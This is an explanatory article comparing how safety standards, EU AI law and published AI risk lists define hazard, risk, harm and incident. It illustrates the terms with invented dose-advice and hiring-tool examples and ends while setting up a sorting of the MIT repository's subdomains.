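# Hazard, Risk, Harm and Incident in the Classification of AI Risks

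## What do hazard, risk, harm and incident mean?

Hazard, risk, harm and incident are basic terms of safety engineering, which tries to prevent aircraft, drugs, machines and workplaces from hurting people. A hazard is something that could do damage. A staircase with a loose tread is a hazard even when nobody uses it. Harm is the damage itself, such as a visitor's broken wrist. Risk combines how probable the harm is with how bad it would be. For the staircase, it is the chance that someone will break a wrist, or a neck, over a year of use. An incident is an event that happened, though safety fields disagree on whether it must have hurt anyone. On most definitions, it is an incident if someone slips on the stairs but catches the handrail.

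Much of the writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence is now organised around the terms hazard, risk, harm and incident. Researchers, companies and governments publish risk lists (catalogues, taxonomies and repositories of what could go wrong with AI systems). Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents, and some AI laws require developers to assess risks and report incidents. These documents often don't distinguish the terms clearly. Suppose a list has three entries, "biased training data", "a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice" and "a patient dies", and calls all three risks. The first is a hazard, the second an event and the third a harm. All three may be part of the same sequence of events, so anyone who counts the entries may count that sequence three times. Older safety fields have used written definitions for decades, so this section starts with their vocabulary.

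### The vocabulary of ISO and IEC

A general set of definitions comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and the IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, are federations of national standards bodies. Guide 51 is their guidance for the committees that write safety requirements into standards, and it applies to any product, process, service or system. Five of its terms matter most here:

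- **Harm** is "injury or damage to the health of people", and also damage to property or the environment.
- A **hazard** is a "potential source of harm".
- A **hazardous situation** is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards.
- A **hazardous event** is an "event that can cause harm".
- **Risk** is a "combination" of two things: how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be.

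The other four definitions all depend on the definition of harm, which depends on none of them. Anything a standard leaves out of harm is therefore also left out of its hazards and risks, and standards differ in what they leave out. ISO's workplace standard *Occupational health and safety management systems* (ISO 45001, 2018) defines a hazard as a source that could cause injury and ill health, so a machine that could only damage itself is not a hazard. *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, includes production losses and increased liabilities in the harm that a hazard can cause. A leaked home address or an unfair refusal of a loan does not fit easily into any of these kinds of harm.

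A hazard can exist without any event. A loose stair tread is a hazard even at night, when the building is locked. A hazardous situation arises when somebody starts up the stairs, and a hazardous event occurs when the tread shifts underfoot, whether or not the climber is harmed. The 2014 edition of the ISO/IEC guide replaced the older term "harmful event" with "hazardous event", which made it clearer that an event can be hazardous because of the harm it could have caused.

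ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which is less demanding than the everyday meaning. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. On this view, all products and systems contain hazards, so all of them carry some risk even after every precaution. In its guide, ISO/IEC advises writers to avoid "safe" as a label where they can, and to prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because readers may take the word as a promise of no risk. Finding a hazard in a product is therefore not enough to show that the product is unsafe, because someone still has to estimate the risk and judge whether it is tolerable.

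The 2014 edition is the third and still appears to be current. The catalogue record of ISO/IEC (2014) shows no successor and a periodical review under way since 15 October 2024, and the web store of ANSI, the American standards institute, lists it as the most recent edition. In February 2026 the IEC issued a companion guide on people who work alongside autonomous machines, *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026). It cites the 2014 guide as a normative reference, so the content of the 2014 guide counts among its requirements.

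### What makes a risk large or small

Clause 5 of Guide 51 breaks risk into its elements. The first is the severity of the harm that can result from the hazard. The second is the probability of that harm, which ISO/IEC treat as a function of three things:

1. exposure to the hazard;
2. the occurrence of a hazardous event;
3. the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm.

In the staircase example, exposure is how many people use the stairs and how often. The event is the tread giving way. A handrail, good lighting and quick reflexes make it possible to avoid or limit the fall. Severity depends on the height of the fall and on who falls. Each element can change while the others stay the same. For example, if the building's owner locks the door to the stairs, exposure and risk both drop to zero, even though the tread is still loose.

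The guide defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, and probability as a "function" of the three factors, but it gives no formula, which leaves each industry to choose its own scales and arithmetic. Other safety fields use much the same structure. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines safety risk as the predicted probability and severity of a hazard's consequences. ISO's workplace standard has a matching definition for occupational risk, but it also gives a much broader definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty", which comes from a different tradition of risk management.

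Identifying hazards and assessing risks also require different kinds of work. ISO/IEC ask the assessor to identify the likely users, then the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then each hazard at every stage from installation to disposal. The assessor then estimates the risk from each hazard, decides whether it is tolerable and, if it is not, reduces it. Hazards can be listed without any numbers, but estimating risk requires at least a rough idea of frequency and severity, which a catalogue of hazards does not contain.

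### Incident, accident and near miss

Guide 51 defines sixteen terms, but "incident" is not one of them. ISO/IEC do use the word in the guide, where they advise committees to gather incident data and warn that a product with no incident history does not necessarily carry a low risk. The omission is understandable because the guide is for people who design products and draft standards, mostly before anything has gone wrong. Incident investigators need a definition, and they have written separate ones in different fields.

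Aviation has the sharpest distinction between accidents and incidents. Under the European Union's law on air safety investigations, *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), an accident is an occurrence in the operation of an aircraft in which someone is killed or seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major structural damage or goes missing. An incident is any occurrence "other than an accident" that "affects or could affect the safety of operation". A serious incident is an incident whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. Singapore's Ministry of Transport, in *Definition of aviation accident, serious incident and incident*, lists examples of serious incidents such as a near collision that forces an avoidance manoeuvre, a take-off from a closed runway, and a cockpit fire that the crew put out.

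These categories have legal consequences. European Union law generally requires an investigation of every accident and serious incident, while authorities may investigate lesser incidents if they expect to learn something. Whether an event counts as an accident does not depend only on whether it caused harm. Serious injuries include a broken bone or more than 48 hours in hospital, but not simple fractures of fingers, toes or nose. A passenger who breaks a finger in turbulence has been harmed in the ordinary sense, but the event is still an incident.

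SM ICG (2014), a group of aviation regulators, defines a hazard as a condition that could cause or contribute to an aircraft incident or accident. This differs from Guide 51, which ties hazards only to harm, because an incident may end with nobody hurt. The group also notes that some states' definitions mention only conditions, while their examples include objects, such as a component prone to failure. The same ambiguity arises when the object is a piece of software.

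Occupational safety uses two definitions of "incident". The glossary entry *Incident* from ERA, the European Union's railway agency, uses the ISO 45001 definition: an occurrence arising from work that "could or does result in injury and ill health". An incident that injures somebody may be called an accident, and one that could have injured somebody but did not is a near miss, or "close call", so accidents are one kind of incident. HSE instead uses "adverse event" as the umbrella term and divides it into accidents, where someone is hurt or falls ill, and incidents, where nobody does. Incidents cover near misses and "undesired circumstances", such as untrained nurses handling heavy patients. In that example nothing has happened yet. It is a hazardous situation in Guide 51's terms, but HSE classes it as an incident.

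An investigator who moves from one workplace document to the other therefore has to relearn whether an accident counts as an incident. The meaning of "near miss" is more consistent. It is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and in Guide 51's terms it can be described as a hazardous event that ends without harm.

HSE has good reasons for recording near misses. Often only luck determines whether an undesired circumstance leads to a near miss or an accident, so employers can learn the same lesson from either. Learning from a near miss is easier because there is no injured colleague to look after or lawsuit to fear, and witnesses speak more freely. A worker may readily admit to turning the wrong valve because all the valves look alike, but say they have no idea how it happened if someone was scalded. HSE therefore advises employers to decide how deeply to investigate by considering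 what the event could have led to and how likely it is to recur, not just the injury it caused this time.

### A worked example: the dose assistant

An invented case shows how the terms relate. A clinic uses an AI assistant to answer questions about drug doses. Over a year it answers 200,000 questions, each about one patient, and 200 of the answers, or one in 1,000, are wrong. Clinicians check the answers before acting on them and catch 95 per cent of the wrong ones, so patients receive 10 wrong doses. Five of those doses injure the patient.

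| Term | In the clinic | Number in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant is prone to give wrong doses | One, present all year |
| Hazardous situation | A patient's dose depends on an answer from the assistant | 200,000 |
| Hazardous event | The assistant gives a wrong dose | 200 |
| Near miss | A wrong answer that injures nobody | 195 |
| Harm | A patient's injury | 5 |
| Risk | The probability of injury combined with its severity | 1 in 40,000 per question, at a severity still to be stated |

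The elements of risk from clause 5 can be read straight off the numbers. Exposure is 200,000 questions. The hazardous event occurs once in 1,000 of them. The possibilities of avoiding harm come in two stages: a clinician misses one wrong answer in 20, and a wrong dose that gets through injures one patient in two. Multiplication works here because each fraction applies to what the previous step left over:

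200,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 5 injuries a year

Without the first factor, the same product gives the probability for a single question, 1 in 40,000.

That figure is a probability, and a risk also includes severity. The probability would be the same whether five patients had an afternoon of nausea or five patients died. Medicine has scales for grading severity. Cooper, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, reviewed 21 ways of grading harm in general practice and built a new one. It runs from mild harm, which should resolve within hours, through moderate and severe harm to death. A clinic can compare a risk stated as "one in 40,000 per question, mild" with other risks.

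An average can also hide differences in risk between groups, and ISO/IEC ask assessors to estimate the risk for each affected group of users. Suppose that 20,000 of the 200,000 questions are about children, who suffer four of the five injuries. The hazard is the same for children and adults, but the risk of injury is 1 in 5,000 for each question about a child and 1 in 180,000 for each question about an adult.

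The label in the first row is debatable. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, points out that wrong information cannot injure anyone directly but is one link in a chain of causes. Many companies therefore reserve "hazard" for the last link before the hazardous situation, which in the clinic would be the drug at the wrong strength. Others use the word for any outward behaviour or failure of the device that contributes to harm, which would include the assistant's errors. The consultancy considers both readings compatible with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices.

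The choice affects the middle of the table. If the hazard is the drug at the wrong strength, patients are exposed to it ten times a year, when they receive a wrong dose, instead of 200,000 times. The five injuries and the risk of 1 in 40,000 per question do not change. The broader reading is more practical for assessing the assistant, since it attaches the hazard to the assistant itself. A pharmacist assessing the drug might reasonably prefer the narrower reading.

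In 190 of the 195 near misses a clinician stepped in, and in the other five the patient took the wrong dose but by luck was not harmed. Patient-safety researchers often separate these two kinds of case. The World Health Organization, in *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), reserves "near miss" for an incident that did not reach the patient, which fits the 190 and excludes the five. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents, no harm incidents*, a study of emergency care for children, uses "no harm incident" for one that reaches the patient and does no damage, which fits the five. Cooper and colleagues likewise distinguish "no harm" from "no harm outcome due to mitigating action", as when a pharmacist who knew the patient corrected a prescription for two tablets a day instead of one. The distinction has some value for a clinic because it separates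 the errors that checking caught from those it missed.

The number of incidents the clinic had depends on the rulebook, even when each one is applied to the same year and, for comparison, extended to cover a clinic.

| Definition | Incidents | What happens to the five injuries |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, aviation | 195 | They are accidents, if serious enough |
| ERA, quoting ISO 45001 | 200 | They are incidents, and also accidents |
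| HSE, workplaces | 195 near misses, plus the use of an error-prone assistant as an undesired circumstance | They are accidents |
| WHO, health care | 200, plus the hazard itself | They are incidents |

WHO defines an incident as a deviation from usual care that injures a patient or poses a risk of harm, and explicitly includes hazards. Under this definition, a nurse who reports that the assistant tends to confuse two drugs has filed an incident report, even though no wrong answer has reached anyone yet.

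### One hazard, several harms, and the reverse

The assistant's errors can cause different injuries. Too high a dose of a sedative can stop a patient's breathing, and too low a dose of an antibiotic can let an infection spread. Some of the damage may not be physical. Cooper and colleagues describe a patient with a known penicillin allergy who was prescribed amoxicillin, a penicillin. The patient received a different drug after the error was discovered, but reported a loss of trust in doctors and extreme anxiety about taking the replacement. The researchers grade this as moderate harm. By that standard, a few of the clinic's 190 caught errors might also count as harms if the patients learned of them and were distressed.

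Each of these harms has its own probability and severity, and so its own risk. A list whose only entry is "wrong dose advice" includes one hazard but leaves out at least three risks.

The same harm can also come from different hazards, and the assistant is only one of many that can cause an overdose. Cooper and colleagues describe a child with epilepsy who needed a ventilator after receiving five times the prescribed dose of phenobarbital, because the pharmacy's label gave the wrong strength for the liquid. In another of their cases, a diabetic patient had two insulin injections half an hour apart because the second carer did not know about the first. Neither case involved any software. If the clinic switched off its assistant, bad labels and poor handovers would still cause some overdoses.

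Several hazards can also contribute to one injury. A patient might be hurt because the assistant doubled a dose and a label made the doubled dose look normal to the clinician who checked it. Classifying that injury under a single hazard would leave out half of the explanation.

### Better checking and the hazard that remains

Suppose the clinic trains its staff to catch 99 per cent of the wrong answers instead of 95. Two wrong doses then get through in a year and injure one patient. The risk falls from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 200,000 per question. The assistant still gives 200 wrong answers, so the hazard is unchanged. The number of near misses rises from 195 to 199.

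The risk can also rise without any change in the software. If clinicians grow tired, or come to trust a tool that is right 999 times in 1,000, and catch only 80 per cent of the wrong doses, then 40 wrong doses reach patients and 20 people are hurt. The risk has quadrupled to 1 in 10,000. With no checking there would be 100 injuries, or 1 in 2,000. The clinicians' checks had lowered that risk to 1 in 40,000, which is what ISO/IEC call the residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures are in place.

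This is why ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks those measures, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Design comes first because a protection built into the product is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Under the guide, designers should also plan for misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour, which would include a busy clinician copying an answer without reading it.

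For the dose assistant, a warning on the screen would be information for users. A filter that blocks any answer above a drug's maximum dose would be a guard, but it would not catch doses that are too low. Inherently safe design might mean an assistant that cannot state a dose and only opens a page of the clinic's drug handbook. This would remove the hazard of a wrong dose from the assistant, but the assistant could still open the wrong page. Clinicians would also have to go back to reading doses from a printed table, which they could misread in a hurry. ISO/IEC ask designers to make sure that a measure against one risk does not create another, intolerable risk.

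## Why do standards define risk in two ways?

The risk of 1 in 40,000 per question is a risk to the clinic's patients. The clinic's finance director may also keep a list of risks, such as a lawsuit, a price rise by the assistant's supplier, or staff saving fewer hours than the budget assumes. One ISO definition of risk covers everything on that list, including a price rise that injures nobody, and the main international standards on managing AI use it. European AI law uses the definition in Guide 51. A company that follows both the standards and the law has to use "risk" in two senses, sometimes about the same system.

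### Risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives

ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), ISO's general guide to managing risk in any organisation, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Its companion vocabulary is ISO 31073, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022). An objective is a result to be achieved, uncertainty is a lack of information relevant to that objective, and an effect is a deviation from what is expected, which can be positive, negative or both.

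Suppose the clinic bought the assistant to save 2,000 staff hours a year, but the actual saving could be anywhere from 1,200 to 3,000. Under ISO 31073's definition, the risk includes the chance of saving 3,000 hours as well as the chance of saving 1,200. The standard also lists increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity as one way of treating it. Guide 51 has no equivalent because it covers only harmful outcomes.

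| Term | Meaning in ISO 31073 | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Anything that, alone or in combination, could give rise to risk | The assistant; a supplier without competitors |
| Event | An occurrence, or a change in circumstances | A wrong answer; a price rise |
| Consequence | The outcome of an event, as it affects objectives | A compensation claim; an overspent budget |
| Likelihood | The chance of something happening, in numbers or in words | 200 wrong answers a year; "a price rise is unlikely" |
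| Hazard | A source of potential harm | The assistant's tendency to give wrong doses |

A hazard can be a risk source, but many risk sources are not hazards. For example, a supplier without competitors is a risk source but not a hazard, because it threatens a clinic's budget but not anyone's health. ISO 31073 defines hazard in terms of harm but doesn't define harm, so readers have to rely on their own understanding of it. ISO prefers "likelihood" to "probability" because English speakers tend to read "probability" as a mathematical term, and the standard also has to cover judgements expressed in words.

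The objectives are usually those of the organisation that manages the risk. ISO limits the vocabulary to "risks faced by organizations", though it allows many kinds of objectives, including health and safety. If the clinic aims for no patient to come to harm, the five injuries a year are effects on its objectives. If its goals are only staff hours and costs, the injuries get onto its list through their costs, such as compensation claims. ISO notes that objectives relate to the needs of all relevant "interested parties", meaning anyone a decision can affect, but the organisation still writes the objectives.

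ISO's current notes on "event" don't mention incidents or accidents, but they do explain that an event can be something expected that fails to happen, such as a monthly update of drug data that never arrives. The notes in Guide 73, the 2009 vocabulary that ISO 31073 replaced, allowed "incident" or "accident" as other names for an event, and "near miss", "close call" or "incident" for an event without consequences. An "incident" could therefore involve damage or not, a point on which aviation and workplace safety already differ. ISO has dropped those notes, but users of its AI guidance still inherit them, because *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), or ISO/IEC 23894, takes some of its terms from Guide 73, which ISO had replaced the year before.

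### Why ISO widened the definition

In 2002 the two meanings were much closer. That year's edition of Guide 73 defined risk as the combination of the probability of an event and its consequence, and it referred readers to Guide 51 for safety. The 2009 edition redefined risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. In the introduction to its current vocabulary, ISO explains that the definition is broad because organisations increasingly use one process to manage opportunities as well as threats. A board deciding whether to open a second clinic wants to weigh possible gains and losses together, while an engineer deciding where to put a guard rail mainly needs to consider possible harm. ISO also accepts that specialist fields may need to replace its general terms with their own.

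The two definitions lead to nearly the same calculation. ISO 31073 expresses the "level of risk" as a combination of consequences and their likelihood, which a safety engineer would recognise. The definitions differ in which consequences the calculation includes.

Suppose that each of the clinic's five injuries a year costs it €40,000 in compensation. It expects to pay €200,000 a year, but a year with ten injuries would cost €400,000. An insurer offers to cover all claims for a fixed €230,000 a year. ISO 31073 counts insurance as a way to treat risk, and buying it would remove the uncertainty from the clinic's budget. But the clinic would still expect five injuries a year, and the chance of injury would still be 1 in 40,000 per question, so it would not have reduced the risk in Guide 51's sense.

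ISO/IEC 23894 warns that the different definitions of risk "can often cause confusion", and describes the disagreement as being about whether positive outcomes count. The insurance example points to a disagreement about whose losses count, which would remain even if ISO removed positive outcomes from its definition.

### Accounts from risk analysts

Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, two engineers who worked on the safety of nuclear plants, gave an account that fits either meaning. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), they proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario *s* then has a likelihood *p* and a damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

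R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …}

If four of the clinic's five injuries are an afternoon of nausea and the other is a death, its risk is listed as two entries, nausea at 1 in 50,000 per question and death at 1 in 200,000. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shortcut of multiplying probability by consequence because it makes very different risks look equal. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death both come to 0.001 expected deaths. They also proposed a catch-all scenario for whatever the analysts had not thought of, since no list is complete.

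Like Guide 51, they distinguished hazard from risk, but they did not specify the unit of damage. An analyst can use *x* for injuries to patients or for euros lost by the clinic, and the formula works equally well.

The 2018 glossary of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional association, gives seven qualitative definitions of risk, beginning with "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence". It separately lists ways of measuring risk, including Kaplan and Garrick's set and the combination of probability and severity. On this account, risk is the possibility that something bad will happen, and the formula in Guide 51 is a way to describe how large that risk is. An accident is therefore still a risk when nobody can put a probability on it, whereas under Guide 51's wording someone could reply that no risk has been established yet. The word "unfortunate" excludes gains, but another of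 the seven definitions, which refers to deviation from a reference value, includes them.

### Who took which meaning for AI

The AI standards from the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee follow ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a vocabulary of AI terms, repeats its definition of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the standard that auditors use to certify how a company manages its AI, shortens the definition to "effect of uncertainty". ISO/IEC 23894 mirrors the clauses of ISO 31000 and adds advice for organisations that develop or use AI.

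The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), combines the two meanings. It defines risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the magnitude of its consequences, which is close to Guide 51's definition without the word "harm". It also adapts ISO 31000's idea that consequences can be positive, negative or both. For negative impacts, risk depends on the size and likelihood of the harm, which can be to individuals, communities, society and the planet as well as to organisations. A company using the framework can therefore record lost revenue and a wrongful arrest in the same list, provided it states who bears each loss or harm.

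Article 3(2) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) defines risk almost word for word as Guide 51 does, by the probability and severity of harm. (The Act separately defines "systemic risk", a term for the most capable general-purpose models.) The Act does not define harm, but its fifth recital, which is not binding, mentions material and immaterial harm, including physical, psychological, societal and economic harm. This range is much wider than the injuries and damage in Guide 51. The legislators adopted the structure of Guide 51's definition but left much of its content to be settled elsewhere, partly in technical standards.

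### The Joint Research Centre's criticism

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write harmonised standards for the Act's requirements on high-risk AI systems. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding requirements. CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards for this purpose, so how ISO/IEC's texts defined risk mattered a good deal.

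Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, suggested additions to the scope of future European standards in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*. According to the JRC's 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, international AI standards tend to aim at "protecting the objectives of organisations using AI", while the Act is about risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The JRC sees fundamental differences between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals, and recommends product safety standards as a starting point.

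This is a fair description of scope, since ISO itself limits its vocabulary to risks that organisations face, but it understates what the AI standards contain. ISO and IEC advise organisations to consult outside groups, who can help define fairness criteria and identify bias, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals and societies. Even so, the organisation sets its own objectives and decides how much weight to give an applicant's or a patient's loss against them. The JRC also objects that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. This objection excludes ISO/IEC 23894 as it stands, and it would apply even if the definitions matched.

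### The unfinished European standard

The European committee on AI declined to develop the risk management standard jointly with ISO/IEC because of the "specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Its own draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), uses the same two components of risk as the Act. The draft's scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations", which is the subject of ISO 31073. A short annex covers ISO 31000.

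The draft, as it appears in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, also defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can lead to one of those. Interference can occur without any detriment, so someone who reads your personal data without consent interferes with your right to privacy even if you lose nothing and never find out. A provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or puts its name on one, has to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft does not prescribe the levels.

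As of early December 2026 the standard is still a draft. Finland's consultation ran from 10 May to 9 July (SFS, 2026) and Germany's from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. The standard could meet that date if the committee skips the formal vote, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows for AI standards after a positive consultation. The committee would then leave the comments for the next version, so objections to the definition of harm might not affect the first edition.

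Only one harmonised standard for the Act exists so far, and it covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, records that it took effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC missed the April and August 2025 deadlines for the full set, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the other standards as still in development. Partly because of this delay, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

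Without the European text to work from, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) drew on ISO 31000, ISO 31073 and ISO/IEC 23894 to build a machine-readable vocabulary of AI risks in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*. They considered these standards strong candidates for harmonisation, but the European committee has not followed them on risk management. Golpayegani and colleagues also caution that the harmonised standards may not match the Act's terminology. The European draft does match the Act's definition of risk, but it also defines harm, which the Act's list of definitions does not.

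### One hiring tool in two registers

How an organisation defines risk affects its risk register, the table where it records its risks. In an invented example, a retailer receives 10,000 applications a year for 200 jobs and screens them with an AI tool. The tool wrongly rejects 400 of the 4,000 qualified applicants. Because it marks applicants down for career breaks, it rejects 250 of the 1,000 qualified applicants who have had one, most of them women, and 150 of the other 3,000. A qualified applicant's chance of being wrongly rejected is therefore 1 in 4 with a career break and 1 in 20 without one.

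The retailer still has 3,600 qualified people to choose from and fills all 200 jobs. Its objectives are to hire competent staff and spend less on recruitment, so under ISO 31000 it might record these risks:

- Because the tool marks down career breaks, a rejected applicant may bring a discrimination claim. Likelihood: 1 in 50 a year. Consequence: costs of up to €500,000 and bad publicity.
- Screening may take even less time than planned. Likelihood: about even. Consequence: recruiters have more hours for interviews.

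Under the AI Act's meaning the entry is about the applicant:

- Because the tool marks down career breaks, it may reject a qualified applicant who has had one. Probability: 1 in 4 for each such applicant. Harm: unequal treatment and, for some, the loss of a job. Severity: high for people who urgently need work.

| Fact about the tool | Register of risks to the retailer | Register of risks to applicants |
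|---|---|---|
| It wrongly rejects 400 people a year | Absent, unless a claim or a vacancy follows | Present |
| It rejects people with career breaks five times as often | Only as a reason to expect claims | Present |
| An applicant may sue | Present | Absent |
| It may save more time than planned | Present, as a positive effect | Absent |

A measure that lowers the retailer's risk can raise the risk to applicants. If the retailer makes its rejection letters vaguer, fewer applicants will suspect discrimination, so a claim becomes less likely. But the applicants are no better off, and they may find it harder to challenge the decision.

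The number of people harmed depends on the definition of harm. If each qualified applicant has the same chance of getting one of the 200 jobs, that chance is 1 in 20, so about 20 of the 400 lost a job they would otherwise have got. Under Guide 51, which counts injury and damage to property or the environment, perhaps nobody was harmed. Under the European draft, unequal treatment could count as interference with a fundamental right even for someone who would never have got the job. Even with the Act's form of risk, this case enters the register only if the definition of harm is wide enough.

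Under the ISO 31000 definition, the retailer could still count unfairness to applicants as a risk. If it adopted the objective of rejecting qualified people at the same rate whether or not they have had a career break, the gap between 1 in 4 and 1 in 20 would be an effect on its own objectives. But it could later drop that objective. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include tools for filtering job applications, to address risks to fundamental rights whatever their own objectives. If the retailer buys the tool, the provider is normally the supplier. From December 2027, the supplier's risk register should therefore cover the wrongful rejections, while the retailer's may still contain only the lawsuit and the saved hours.

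## What do published AI risk lists contain?

A supplier that has to fill in a register of risks to applicants can look for ideas in published lists of what might go wrong with AI. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the largest collection of these lists, the AI Risk Repository. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe how they took its 1,725 entries from 74 documents. They call all the entries risks, but many are better described as flaws in models, criminals' actions or job losses.

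### How the MIT team built the repository

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. Each result had to match a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Accepting any of the last three makes sense in a search because authors use them interchangeably. The team screened 7,945 of 17,288 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 it had added another 31 that experts recommended. The last nine came with the repository's fourth version, which also added about 200 categories, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

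The team tried to limit the collection to documents that classify risks. It left out those that discussed only the consequences of AI or that discussed sources of risk in very abstract terms. This limit was hard to apply. One of the 74 documents, a paper by Steimers and Schneider, is about the sources of risk of AI systems, and it was among the four key papers that the team used to check its search.

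Five researchers then copied every risk category and subcategory into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording as far as they could. If a document has a category "Privacy risks" with a subcategory about leaks of sensitive information, both become entries. The same danger also appears many times because different documents mention it, as with unfair discrimination, which 63 per cent of the documents include. The total of 1,725 is therefore a count of headings, although Slattery and colleagues write at one point of "1,725 distinct risks".

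The team adapted the Society for Risk Analysis's broad definition of risk, which requires neither a probability nor a severity, but still discarded 87 entries (5 per cent) that did not fit. One read only "Governance - Regulation", in a source that didn't explain how regulation was a risk. Another, "damage to political and economic institutions", was too broad to code. The team dropped both because they were vague. The second names a harm, but the team kept many other harms. Another 136 entries lacked the details needed to classify their causes, and the team classified 1,480. These figures leave 22 of the 1,725 entries unexplained.

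### Two taxonomies, one for causes and one for subjects

The team sorted the entries in two ways. One, the Causal Taxonomy, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system is deployed. Each criterion also has an "other" option for unclear or combined cases. AI systems are the cause in 42 per cent of entries and humans in 38 per cent. Intentional and unintentional outcomes each account for 35 per cent. Risks that occur after deployment make up 62 per cent of entries, and those that occur before it make up 13 per cent.

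The question about timing is hard to answer because two entries can describe the same sequence of events but name different steps in it. Suppose a developer trains the retailer's hiring tool on biased records, and the tool rejects a qualified applicant a year later. An entry called "biased training data" would belong before deployment, and one called "unfair rejection" after it. Among the repository's entries on unfair discrimination, 16 per cent are classed as before deployment, 61 per cent as after, and 23 per cent as unclear or both. Some of that spread probably comes from different authors naming different steps.

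The Domain Taxonomy sorts entries by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues started from an existing taxonomy of language-model risks, coded batches of 100, 100 and 577 entries, and revised the categories after each batch. They eventually placed 1,506 entries in the taxonomy. A single researcher coded each entry and discussed difficult ones with the others. Nobody outside the team has yet tested whether independent coders would make the same choices.

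Slattery and colleagues describe the subdomains as types of "hazards and harms". They acknowledge that they could not capture the likelihood or severity of the risks, or the interactions between them. In Guide 51's terms, the repository therefore lists things that could give rise to risks or result from them, but not the risks themselves.

A general catalogue can hardly give the size of each risk, because that depends on where people use the system. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), a proposal for reviewing a language model before a particular use, notes that false information may pose a high risk when someone asks a model about politics and a low one when someone asks it for a short story.

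In late 2025, several of the same researchers surveyed 272 experts to get the missing numbers, and published the results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The experts estimated how likely each of the 24 subdomains was to cause harm at five levels of severity over the next five years. The survey ran in three rounds so that they could see each other's reasons and revise their estimates. On average, they put the probability of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics.

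These numbers must be probabilities of some harm that competition might cause, not of the competition named in the heading, since AI companies and states already compete. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may have had different causal pathways in mind.

### Sorting the 24 subdomains by unit

Slattery and colleagues did not separate the hazards from the harms among their subdomains. The sorting below is original, and other readers might place some subdomains differently. The test goes by the subdomain's name, and uses the short published description only to settle what the name means:

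- A **source or condition** could be present for a year without anything happening to anyone.
- An **event or action** is something that happens, or that a person or an AI system does, and it could end without damage.
- A **harm** is a loss or damage that someone or something suffers. Harm has the wide sense of the AI Act's fifth recital here, so it includes psychological, societal and economic damage.
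- A **mixed** subdomain covers more than one of these.

The test does not count consequences that a description adds with words like "leading to" or "resulting in". Almost every description has some, so counting them would classify nearly every subdomain as mixed.

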